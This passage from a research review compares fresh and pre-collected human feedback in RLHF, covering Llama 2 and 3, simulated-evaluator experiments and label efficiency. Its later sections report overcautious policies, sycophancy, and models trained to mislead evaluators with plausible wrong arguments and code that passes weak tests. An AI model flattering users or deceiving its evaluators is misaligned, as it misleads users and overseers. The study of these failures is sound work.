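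This supports the claim that fresh judgements help more than the same number collected beforehand, at least for pleasing evaluators. But only a third of the second set came from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Another third came from best-of-n sampling, which doesn't require updating the policy, so some of the benefit may have come simply from comparing better replies. The policies were also trained on different prompts, because the researchers took many prompts from the conversations in each set.

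Bai and colleagues say the quality of their crowdworkers probably also improved during the project, so the later labels may have been better as well as fresher. A cleaner test would have had the same people label old and new outputs in the same weeks.

Their approach to quality was almost the opposite of Stiennon and colleagues'. They let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and kept those who wrote well rather than those who agreed with the researchers. Agreement was only about 63%. They didn't expect crowdworkers to do much fact-checking, and the crowdworkers often preferred replies with web links that didn't work. Fresh judgements of the latest policy don't improve accuracy if evaluators don't check the links.

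The experiment provides even less evidence about values, because both policies were trained only for helpfulness and the weekly rounds collected no new labels on harm. Earlier, many policies had become overly cautious, for example recommending therapy to anyone who expressed the slightest displeasure. Crowdworkers had been choosing the more harmful reply, which taught the policies what to avoid but gave them few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. More labels of the same kind wouldn't have solved this. The researchers reduced the problem by training on more helpfulness prompts, and planned to ask people to choose the best reply instead.

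### Rounds at a larger scale

Meta used many more labels for Llama 2-Chat, a chatbot with up to 70 billion parameters. According to *Llama 2* (2023), evaluators wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model, and said how much better their choice was. Meta collected about 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last as more evaluators joined and became quicker.

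Ziegler and colleagues and Christiano and colleagues both slowed labelling as training went on. Meta collected about 80% of its comparisons in the second half of the project, so its evaluators spent much more of their effort on relatively capable models. This timing resulted from hiring as well as from a decision about when labels are most useful.

Meta used the rounds to limit distribution shift, but it also kept public comparisons of other models' outputs in the training mixture. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and use data, lists the sources of these comparisons, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Stanford and the question-and-answer network StackExchange. Meta had started with the public comparisons before its own labels arrived. It found that they did no harm and thought they might make the reward model harder to exploit.

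Meta trained five main versions of the policy over the 14 batches. For the first four, it used best-of-n sampling and trained the model to imitate the chosen answers. Only the fifth version added the kind of reinforcement learning that InstructGPT used. The third version learned only from the second version's answers and got worse at some tasks, such as writing rhyming poems. Meta fixed this by putting the best answers from all earlier versions back into the training data. Training only on fresh data can weaken skills that nobody is currently testing, so old data are worth keeping for the policy as well as the reward model.

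It is unclear how much each round contributed. Meta tracked progress between versions mostly with its own reward models, then used GPT-4 as a more neutral judge. GPT-4 rated the latest version above ChatGPT more than 60% of the time. When people compared the largest finished model with ChatGPT on a different set of prompts, it won 36% of the time, tied 31.5%, and lost 32.5%. This is close to even, so the automated measures probably overstate the gains people would have noticed.

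The human evidence on safety is better. Meta had more than 350 people, including specialists in areas such as cybersecurity and election fraud, try to provoke harmful replies, and it used what they found in further training. Over several rounds with the 7-billion-parameter model, the number of successful prompts per person per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. On average, each new model also refused 90% of the prompts that had worked in previous rounds. This is one of the few cases in which people measured an improvement related to values while they were still contributing to training. The result doesn't show that collecting the same number of attacks at the beginning would have helped less, although testers then couldn't have found weaknesses that only later models had.

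As the policies improved, people found their outputs harder to compare. In *Llama 2*, the share of comparisons that evaluators marked as "negligibly better" or "unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted people's choices 80.7% of the time when one reply was significantly better, but only 54.7% of the time for these near-ties, which is close to chance. Bai and colleagues saw a smaller decline in accuracy, from 74% on the starting model's replies to 67% on those from the weekly policies. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, evaluators and researchers agreed up to 85% of the time on the easiest comparisons and about 65% on the hardest, those between two summaries from the same trained policy.

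Continual feedback tends to produce that last kind of comparison. The later labels cover the right outputs, but each is less reliable.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training at Meta, each with new human comparisons and new examples for the model to imitate. As the model improved, evaluators wrote harder prompts that focused on what it still did badly. Meta kept only the comparisons in which one reply was "better" or "significantly better" and discarded near-ties. For some prompts, evaluators also edited the winning reply or told the model how to improve it. This produced a third, better answer, so comparisons could be informative even when both original replies were good.

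Meta trained the reward model on comparisons from every round and used it to choose the best of 10 to 30 answers for the language model to imitate. It then trained the language model with direct preference optimization, mainly on the most recent batches of comparisons, because those were closest to the model's current outputs. Meta also tried ordinary reinforcement learning, but found that it needed more computation and performed worse. So one of the best-documented examples of repeated human feedback didn't use reinforcement learning, in the strict sense, for its final model.

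The rounds also let Meta's staff notice bad habits. In the early rounds, they found too many emojis, exclamation marks and apologies in the training data, and wrote rules to remove or rebalance these examples. This was probably faster than waiting for thousands of comparisons to discourage the habits. This benefit of keeping people involved depends on somebody reading the outputs between rounds, and counting labels doesn't measure it.

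Neither Llama project compared collecting labels in rounds with collecting the same number all at once. Most of Llama 3's data for this stage came from models, so the quality of Llama 3 can't be attributed to human comparisons alone.

### What developers have disclosed since 2025

More recent information about rounds of human comparisons is incomplete. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent public human preference datasets are from NVIDIA's HelpSteer project.

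He describes how a team typically buys comparisons from a data company, which delivers them weekly over perhaps six weeks. The team uses the first deliveries to help settle the labelling instructions, and often throws much of that data away. By the fourth or fifth week, it hopes to see the model improve. If its training process isn't working by then, it still has to use its remaining labelling time, and may end up collecting judgements on models it has little confidence in. Teams also have to reserve specialists in fields such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead, so the timing of a round can depend as much on the supplier's calendar as on how much the policy has changed.

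Lambert uses "on-policy" loosely, to mean comparisons of outputs from the current family of models. By that standard, a label can be several weeks and several model versions old and still count as fresh. The standard is reasonable for a company, but much looser than the one in Ziegler and colleagues' online experiment.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (July 2025) tested how much human labels improved an existing reward model. When people saw only the conversation and two replies, the model's average score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had notes generated by a language model, including guidelines on what to look for in each case, the gain was 1.1 points. When they could also use search engines and leading language models, the gain was 3.2 points. The test didn't vary the timing of the labels, but it supports the argument for collecting them in batches, because looking things up takes time that a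 continuously running system may not allow.

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) used no human evaluators during policy training. No annotators helped build its reinforcement learning dataset, which paired 1.25 million prompts with reference answers. People ranked replies to real users' questions only to test how well the reward models predicted human preferences.

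## How much a fresh label is worth, and which comparisons to ask for

If fresh labels are better than old ones, it matters how many old labels each fresh one replaces. Keeping evaluators at work throughout a run probably makes sense if a fresh label replaces ten old ones, but probably not if it replaces 1.1. Measuring this takes many training runs with different numbers of labels, so almost all the evidence comes from studies with simulated evaluators. In those studies, people at most judged the finished models.

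### Learning from the policy's own answers

Continual feedback trains the policy on answers it has just written and on new judgements of those answers. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) changed only the answers.

They had a simulated evaluator with 11 billion parameters label a fixed set of comparisons. In what they call offline training, the policy learned directly from those comparisons. In what they call online training, a smaller preference model learned from the same comparisons and then judged pairs of answers that the policy wrote as it trained. Both versions used the same update rule, and neither got new labels from the simulated evaluator. So both had offline feedback in the sense used here, but only the online version learned from on-policy data.

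The on-policy version still had the higher best result on all four datasets, which covered summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. It also generally had the higher win rate when both versions were at the same KL divergence from the starting model.

This is puzzling, because the preference model had no information beyond the original comparisons. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations:

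- **A wider range of answers.** They saved every pair from an on-policy run and trained a new policy on the same pairs in shuffled order. Except on the Chatbot Arena data, this was little better than ordinary offline training. Light shuffling did no harm.
- **Better answers.** They had fully trained on-policy models write both answers in each pair. A policy trained offline on these pairs barely improved on the starting model.
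- **More accurate judgement.** The update rule also turns the policy into a predictor of which answer wins. Offline policies predicted 60% to 70% of the original comparisons correctly and on-policy ones only about half, yet the on-policy ones wrote better answers.
- **The update rule.** They replaced it with simple imitation of the winning answer. The gap remained except on the Chatbot Arena data, although shuffled on-policy pairs now worked about as well as live ones.
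- **Small policies.** Increasing the policy from 770 million to 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap slowly but did not close it.

Offline training worked best when at least one answer in each pair came from the starting model. Pairs with one answer from an early policy and one from a much later policy were less useful, despite the large difference in quality. A policy seems to learn most from answers it could plausibly write at that point in training.

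So some of the advantage people credit to continual feedback needs no new judgements. But the preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original comparisons, and new judgements could help with that.

### Renewing the judgements too

In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) renewed the answers and the judgements together. At each step, the policy wrote two answers to each prompt, a larger language model picked the better one, and the policy learned from that choice immediately. The offline policies learned by direct preference optimization from human comparisons collected in advance. Human raters then compared the best online policy with the best offline one.

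| Task | Raters preferred online | Tie | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 63.7% | 28.6% | 7.7% |
| Helpfulness | 58.6% | 21.2% | 20.2% |
| Harmlessness | 60.3% | 35.9% | 3.8% |

The online policies wrote longer answers, which raters often prefer, but on the summaries they also scored higher among answers of similar length.

However, the judge had changed along with the timing, and the quality of the judge mattered a great deal. Raters gave the online policy's summaries an average of 3.95 out of 5 when the large model had judged its training, but only 3.41 when the judge was no bigger than the policy. Offline training on human labels averaged 3.46, so fresh judgements from the weaker judge were about as useful as old judgements from people.

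Guo and colleagues also ran a test that kept the judge more nearly constant. They trained another policy on its own current answers, but a fixed reward model, trained earlier on AI feedback, judged them. This policy won less than 30% of comparisons with the one that received fresh judgements. The result suggests that new judgements help beyond the benefit of new answers, although a reward model is also a cruder judge than the model it learned from.

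Guo and colleagues report that the method needed about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples, to visibly change the policy's behaviour. A language model can supply that many judgements cheaply, but people can't, so continual human feedback would need a method that learns much more from each label.

### Training after every 64 labels

Asghari and colleagues set out to build one at Google DeepMind. They started with a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's open language model, and 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science. Their simulated evaluator was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. It scored both answers, used the Bradley-Terry formula to convert the scores into a probability of preferring each one, and chose at random according to those probabilities, so like a person it sometimes picked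 the answer it would usually reject.

They compared offline, batched and fully online feedback, plus a fourth schedule that was fully online and also chose which answers to ask about. The basic fully online method repeats four steps:

1. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts, and the evaluator compares two of the 16, picked at random.
2. The reward model adjusts slightly to fit the 64 new choices.
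3. The policy learns from the two compared answers, and from the two that the reward model now scores highest and lowest.
4. The policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 more prompts and learns from the reward model's scores alone.

The evaluator sees only two of every 32 answers, and the reward model generalizes from them to the rest. When Asghari and colleagues removed the reward model and trained the policy directly on the evaluator's choices, it did somewhat better than with offline feedback but much worse than with the full method.

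Earlier online methods had a serious problem, which the researchers call "tanking": the policy improves for a while and then collapses. They traced the cure to a small change in the update. For each answer in a pair, the policy receives the signal

signal = p − 1/2 + ε

Here p is the reward model's estimate of the probability that this answer beats the other one. A positive signal makes the answer more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. They added the small positive constant ε, which they call an "affirmative nudge".

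Suppose p is 0.7 for the better answer and 0.3 for the worse one. Without ε, the signals are +0.2 and −0.2. With an illustrative ε of 0.05, they become +0.25 and −0.15. This plausibly helps because making an answer less likely doesn't control which answers become more likely instead, and those may be worse. Adding ε makes encouragement slightly stronger than discouragement overall, which favours the kinds of answer the policy already gives. Asghari and colleagues also tried lowering the learning rate and going back to a version saved before the collapse, but both gave worse results than adding ε.

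### Choosing the most informative pair

The fourth schedule replaces the random pick in step 1. Asghari and colleagues added 100 small scoring networks to the reward model, which increased its size by less than 5%. The networks start with different random weights but train on the same labels. Their scores tend to be similar for kinds of answer that the labels have settled and to differ for other kinds.

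Sixteen answers form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 networks each estimate the probability that one answer beats the other, and the system sends the evaluator the pair whose estimates have the largest variance. Variance measures how much the networks disagree, not how evenly matched the answers are. If all 100 networks estimate 50%, the variance is zero, and they would learn little from one more label. If half estimate 90% and the other half 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would be evidence against one group's estimates.

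One prompt asked whether a remark about the water in vegetables was positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Christiano and colleagues had used the same idea in 2017 with three reward models.

With fewer than 20,000 labels, this schedule matched the win rate that offline feedback reached with 200,000. The other two schedules also did much better than offline feedback.

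The timing of labels and the choice of pairs to label may not account for the whole tenfold gain. The online policies learned from the best and worst of 16 answers, while the offline policy learned from random pairs. Training on the best and worst answers needs no additional labels, and an offline method could probably do it too.

### Where the 1,000-fold figure comes from

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million labels collected their way would do as much as a billion offline labels. They fitted a curve to the results of each method:

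w(n) = 1 − 0.5(n/a)^(−b)

Here w is the win rate against the starting model after n labels. At n = a, the fitted win rate is 50%, which means no improvement. The larger b is, the faster the win rate approaches 100% as labels accumulate.

A made-up example shows how a tenfold gain can grow. Offline feedback has a = 20 and b = 0.1, and the online method has a = 200 and b = 0.2.

- **20,000 online labels:** n/a is 100, and 100^(−0.2) is about 0.40, so the win rate is about 80%.
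- **200,000 offline labels:** n/a is 10,000, and 10,000^(−0.1) is also about 0.40, so the win rate is again about 80%. The online method needs a tenth as many labels.
- **1 million online labels:** n/a is 5,000, and 5,000^(−0.2) is about 0.18, so the win rate is about 91%.
- **The offline equivalent:** (n/20)^0.1 has to equal 5,000^0.2, so n/20 is 5,000 squared, or 25 million. That makes n 500 million, and the gain is now 500-fold.

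The result depends heavily on the ratio of the two values of b. Call the ratio k. If the gain is tenfold at 20,000 labels, then at a million labels it is

gain = 10 × 50^(k − 1)

A ratio of 2 gives 500, as in the example. A ratio of about 2.18 gives the 1,000 that Asghari and colleagues project, and 1.8 gives only about 230. A modest error in either fitted curve could therefore change the answer severalfold.

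The 1,000-fold gain is also a projection far beyond the data, unlike the tenfold gain, which was measured, and nobody is likely to test it directly. The experiment had 200,000 training prompts, while the projection compares a million online labels with a billion offline ones, which are five and 5,000 times that number. The formula also assumes that both win rates would eventually approach 100%. If the offline win rate levels off below that, no number of offline labels would catch up, and the ratio would be meaningless.

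### Whose preferences the policy learned

The reward model that supplied the training labels also judged the finished policies, on 1,000 new prompts. The experiment therefore measures how quickly a policy learns the preferences of one Gemini-based model. If that model overrates some kind of answer, a policy trained with a more efficient method will learn to produce such answers sooner, and its win rate will rise.

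The simulated evaluator also replied at once and kept the same standards throughout, unlike Ziegler and colleagues' evaluators. But pairs on which the scoring networks disagree often differ in meaning, so people might find them easier to judge than the near-ties that Meta's evaluators struggled with. Someone would have to try it with people to find out.

Asghari and colleagues didn't measure honesty, harm or any other aspect of values. Their only evidence on accuracy is one example, which they chose to illustrate the difference between the offline and online policies. In this word problem, a person walking at 10 km/h would have covered 20 km more at 14 km/h, and the task is to find how far they walked. The offline policy answered 33.33 km and rejected all four answer options, while the online policy correctly answered 50 km.

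### Does choosing the comparisons help?

Other methods try to change which answers the policy writes in the first place. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, propose DEPO, which adds a bonus to the training objective for kinds of answer that past comparisons have hardly covered. The bonus depends on

b = γ √(ψᵀ V⁻¹ ψ)

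Here ψ is a list of numbers describing how two answers differ, V records the differences that earlier comparisons covered, and γ sets the size of the bonus.

In a simplified example, answers can differ only in length and formality, and V starts at 1 for each. After 99 comparisons of answers one unit apart in length and 3 of answers one unit apart in formality, V is 100 for length and 4 for formality. A new pair one unit apart in length gets γ/√100, or 0.1γ. A new pair one unit apart in formality gets γ/√4, or 0.5γ, which is five times as much. The real method uses 512 dimensions taken from the language model's internal activity, and they have no convenient names.

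Zhang and colleagues ran three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, using a reward model to simulate the evaluator. On general prompts, DEPO's win rate was 92.8%, compared with 91.2% for direct preference optimization without a bonus and 92.4% for the best rival bonus. On prompts from the same source as the training data, the win rates were 74.1%, 72.5% and 73.2%, respectively. DEPO's advantage over the rival is small, given reported uncertainties of around half a point. All the methods scored within 0.2 points of each other on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

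The gains were larger in programming, but no human or simulated evaluator took part there; the preferred program was the one that passed more tests. DEPO solved 62.5% of easy problems and 18.8% of medium ones, compared with 57.6% and 14.5% without a bonus.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares choosing pairs of answers at random with a strategy that favours prompts on which the model is uncertain and then filters pairs by the gap between their reward scores. The strategy gave little or no benefit over random choice in tests on two standard datasets with models of up to 7 billion parameters. The paper's explanation is that current models already start with strong abilities, and that their own answers vary enough for random pairs to be informative.

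This doesn't contradict Asghari and colleagues, since a gap between scores is different from disagreement among 100 networks. It does suggest that selection helps only when the measure of uncertainty is good. Such a measure is harder to get for methods like direct preference optimization, which have no separate reward model. Chen and colleagues list using reward uncertainty without an explicit reward estimate as an unsolved problem. For someone planning a project now, learning from current answers looks like a safer use of effort than an elaborate way of choosing among them.

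### Combining old and new comparisons

Most developers already have old comparisons, so they have to decide how many new ones to add. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *LIONs* with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. They trained it first on existing comparisons, most of them made by people, and then on pairs of its own answers that another model had ranked. GPT-4o compared the resulting answers with GPT-3.5's on 500 difficult requests.

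| Training after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate on chat requests | Average on knowledge and reasoning tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 54.67 |
| 10,000 old pairs | 12.7% | 55.31 |
| 10,000 old and 1,000 new | 12.7% | 55.32 |
| 10,000 old and 5,000 new | 13.4% | 55.31 |
| 10,000 old and 10,000 new | 14.6% | 55.32 |
| 100,000 old pairs | 14.9% | 55.96 |

On the chat requests, 20,000 mixed pairs did almost as well as 100,000 old ones. On the other tests, the new pairs made no difference, while more old pairs helped slightly. Yu and colleagues suggest that a model is unlikely to gain new knowledge from comparisons of its own answers. The old pairs came from many models, so they could contain facts and methods that the model being trained lacked. This is a reason not to rely on fresh comparisons alone when the goal is accuracy.

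The label count also understates the work behind the new pairs. For each pair, the judge ranked five answers and the researchers kept the best and the worst, so producing 10,000 pairs meant ranking 50,000 answers. For people, that would have been much more work than making 10,000 ordinary comparisons.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment*, provide a theoretical reason to keep old data. Their method trains on every new comparison together with a random sample of old ones. They consider a simplified problem in which the reward depends on d features of an answer, and the old comparisons leave d′ of those features poorly covered. With T new comparisons, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the gap between the learned policy and the best one is at most about

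√(d × d′ / T)

No method that uses only new comparisons, or only T old ones, can guarantee a gap smaller than about √(d² / T) in the worst case. If d is 100 and d′ is 25, combining old and new comparisons therefore takes roughly a quarter as many new ones for the same guarantee. The old data can help even if it contains no good answers, as long as it covers enough kinds of difference that evaluators don't have to start from nothing.

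The omitted constants can be large because they grow exponentially with the range of the reward. Bose and colleagues tested the method only on an artificial problem with 500 possible responses. Starting with 500 old comparisons and adding new ones, the method came closer to the best policy than the same total number of only old or only new comparisons did. The *LIONs* results suggest the same for a real language model.

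### When more data brings little

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) are more pessimistic about the returns from additional data. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy on more than 200,000 prompts, using a fixed reward model to score its answers. The reward rose steadily, but performance in mathematics and programming improved quickly and then levelled off.

Asghari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that current RLHF gains little from more preference data, but the 200,000 items were prompts, and the plateau appeared while the reward model stayed the same. When Hou and colleagues gave the reward model more training data, it became better at picking correct solutions to maths problems. With the total number of solutions fixed, covering more questions helped more than collecting more solutions per question. This is useful to anyone buying labels, although these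 labels recorded whether a solution was correct, which is not a matter of opinion.

New prompts can even hurt performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports a noticeable drop when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, and attributes it to a shortage of good prompts.

Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies benefited less. With the same 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on reasoning tasks fell from 4.4% for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for a 200-billion-parameter one. They suspect that errors in the reward model are limiting the policies' gains. If so, fresh labels might be worth more for large policies than for the small ones in most of these experiments. Hou and colleagues couldn't test this because they never updated the reward model during training.

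## When models learn to please or mislead their evaluators

The main objection to keeping people involved throughout training is that the policy learns from their regular mistakes too, especially if the training method learns a lot from each label. Evaluators are short of time, leave many claims unchecked, and tend to like answers that agree with them. The more of their judgements go into training, the better the policy gets at satisfying people with these faults.

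Fresh labels correct the reward model's mistakes about how evaluators would judge new kinds of output, but when the evaluators are wrong, new labels repeat their error.

### How a missed error becomes a reward

Suppose a policy can answer questions in two styles. Plain answers contain a factual error 20% of the time, and confident answers 40%. Evaluators notice half of the errors in plain answers but only a tenth of those in confident ones, because a confident answer doesn't seem to need checking. They therefore notice an error in 10% of plain answers and 4% of confident ones.

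An evaluator now compares one answer of each style. If they notice an error in only one answer, they pick the other. Otherwise they pick at random.

- They notice an error only in the plain answer 9.6% of the time (0.10 × 0.96).
- They notice an error only in the confident answer 3.6% of the time (0.04 × 0.90).
- The remaining 86.8% of choices split evenly, which gives each style another 43.4%.

The confident answer wins 53% of comparisons, although it is twice as likely to be wrong. In the Bradley-Terry formula, a 53% win rate corresponds to a score gap of log(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12.

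Reinforcement learning amplifies this small preference. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. If β is 0.1, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of a confident answer over a plain one by exp(1.2), or about 3.3. A starting model that used each style half the time would become a policy that is confident 77% of the time. Its error rate would rise from 30% to 35%, but evaluators would think it had improved because they would notice errors in about 5% of its answers, down from 7%.

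More labels wouldn't help, since a million comparisons would only measure the confident style's 53% win rate more precisely. Labels on the latest policy's answers wouldn't help either, because evaluators would miss the same errors in them. Random mistakes do much less damage. If evaluators chose at random on one comparison in ten, the win rate would fall only to 52.7%.

Real evaluators seem to miss more errors when the wording is confident. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They gave the models hidden instructions to sound either cautious and unsure or assertive and knowledgeable. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves. The results exclude answers in which the model refused the request.

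| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers marked a factual error | Researchers marked a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

If every error the crowdworkers marked was real, they found more than half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in ordinary ones, and less than a tenth in assertive ones. These shares are rough because each of the researchers' figures is based on about 60 answers at most. But the pattern is striking, given that the instructions asked crowdworkers to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

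Overall ratings were even less sensitive to factual errors. In an earlier experiment with 900 outputs, one group of people marked errors and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered an answer's score the most, while factual errors lowered it much less. Assertiveness and perceived quality had a correlation of 0.68. Hosking and colleagues point out that the causation could run in either direction, since good answers may sound more assured. The evaluators who rewarded copied summaries in 2019 probably relied on a similar shortcut, though theirs happened to favour accuracy.

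### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what the evaluator or user wants to hear. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, using four tests:

- They asked for comments on an argument, poem or maths solution. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like the text or to have written it.
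- They challenged correct answers by asking whether the assistant was sure. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
- They suggested a wrong answer while saying they weren't certain of it. This cut accuracy by up to 27%, with Llama 2 affected the most.
- They credited famous poems to the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

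To test whether human feedback encourages models to agree with users, Sharma and colleagues analyzed 15,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness data. They used GPT-4 to describe how the two replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, then used a statistical model to predict from those descriptions which reply people had chosen. Its predictions were correct 71.3% of the time, about as often as those of a large reward model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed that likelihood by more than about 6 percentage points.

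The researchers also wrote prompts about 266 common misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did much better, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing answer still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers, who had no internet access, usually chose the explained correction, but they did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They did not hold the misconceptions, and people who do might choose worse.

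Biased comments and repeated mistakes became more common during Claude 2's reinforcement learning. But when the researchers used the same reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model, two kinds of sycophancy declined. Claude 2 was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, so earlier training must have contributed.

More recent work suggests that evaluators prefer agreement less strongly than people often assume. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, October 2026) used a language model to grade how strongly each reply validated the user's claim, and whether the claim deserved it. The share of comparisons in which the more validating reply won exceeded the share in which the less validating reply won by 10.6 percentage points in the data from Bai and colleagues and 8.6 in Chatbot Arena. The gap was only 1.5 points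 in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries designed to capture diverse values. In all three datasets, the most common result was that the two replies were equally validating.

Much of this preference was for agreeing with claims that were true. But on invalid claims about moral and personal matters, evaluators favoured validation by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and disfavoured it by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think the difference is partly due to the task. Chatbot Arena's voters pick whichever reply they personally like, while Community Alignment's evaluators may think more explicitly about values. If so, how developers ask for judgements could matter as much as how often they ask.

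Even a weak average preference for sycophantic answers can make a policy more sycophantic. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) show mathematically that the effect depends on comparisons between an answer that endorses a user's false belief and one that corrects it. Under light training, sycophancy increases if evaluators favour the endorsing answer on average, with each preference measured by its log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the endorsing answer is preferred.

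This average can differ from a count of wins. Suppose evaluators choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in three pairs and 10% of the time in a fourth. The log-odds are 0.41 for each of the first three pairs and −2.20 for the fourth, so the average is about −0.25. The reward model would give a higher reward for correcting the user, even though evaluators usually chose agreement in three of the four pairs.

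Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the endorsing answers scored higher on average. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring of several answers, sycophancy increased with the number of answers on those prompts and decreased on the rest. This may explain Sharma and colleagues' mixed results, since the effect of training depends on the prompts used.

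One remedy is to subtract a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that keeps sycophancy from rising above its starting level:

λ = β log(m₁ / m₀)

Here m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over endorsing answers, and m₀ is the same average over correcting ones. If the result is negative, no penalty is needed. If every endorsing answer scores exactly 0.12 higher than every correcting one, λ is 0.12, which cancels the advantage. The method needs a reliable way to detect endorsement, and a policy could learn to exploit a detector's mistakes. Papadatos and Freedman had shown in 2024 that a similar penalty reduces sycophancy when a reward model picks among finished answers. Shapira and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with the minimal version.

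They also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answers, since that person is more likely to share the misconception. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would be a problem for any system that learns from its own users.

### When approval rises and correctness doesn't

Errors that evaluators can't detect are more worrying than sycophancy, which is fairly easy to spot once someone looks for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training produces such errors without anyone intending it.

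The researchers used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program to solve a hard problem, and dozens of tests determined whether the program worked. They trained models with about 7 billion parameters and had people judge the models' answers to 250 questions per task, before and after reinforcement learning.

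The 35 evaluators on the reading task were native English speakers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and had three minutes per question. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each and could run their own tests. Everyone earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody knew which model had produced an output.

For the reading task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. They had noticed that people usually write two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

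| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while correctness hardly changed. In the first case, evaluators choosing between two answers did worse than random guessing.

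The evaluators were diligent. On the reading task, they used all of their three minutes with both models. On programs, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators got worse, depending on the setup, so a few gullible people can't explain the result.

Before training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were often self-contradictory or based on irrelevant evidence. After training, the arguments were consistent, and any invented evidence was more plausible. Wrong programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs tended to pass. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning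 itself.

The reward stayed fixed throughout, but collecting fresh labels during training would probably have strengthened the model's habit of misleading evaluators, unless they had more time or better tools. The evaluators in the study judged the trained model's outputs, as they would in a new round of labelling, and accepted up to 70% of the wrong answers. On these tasks, fresh labels from the same people would have been less accurate than labels on the starting model.

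The models were small, and the time limits were tight for such difficult material. But three minutes is more than many people spend comparing two chatbot replies, so the time limits don't make the result irrelevant to ordinary feedback.

### Critics and debate

The natural response is to help evaluators notice more flaws. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models at OpenAI to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless", mostly in tasks other than coding.

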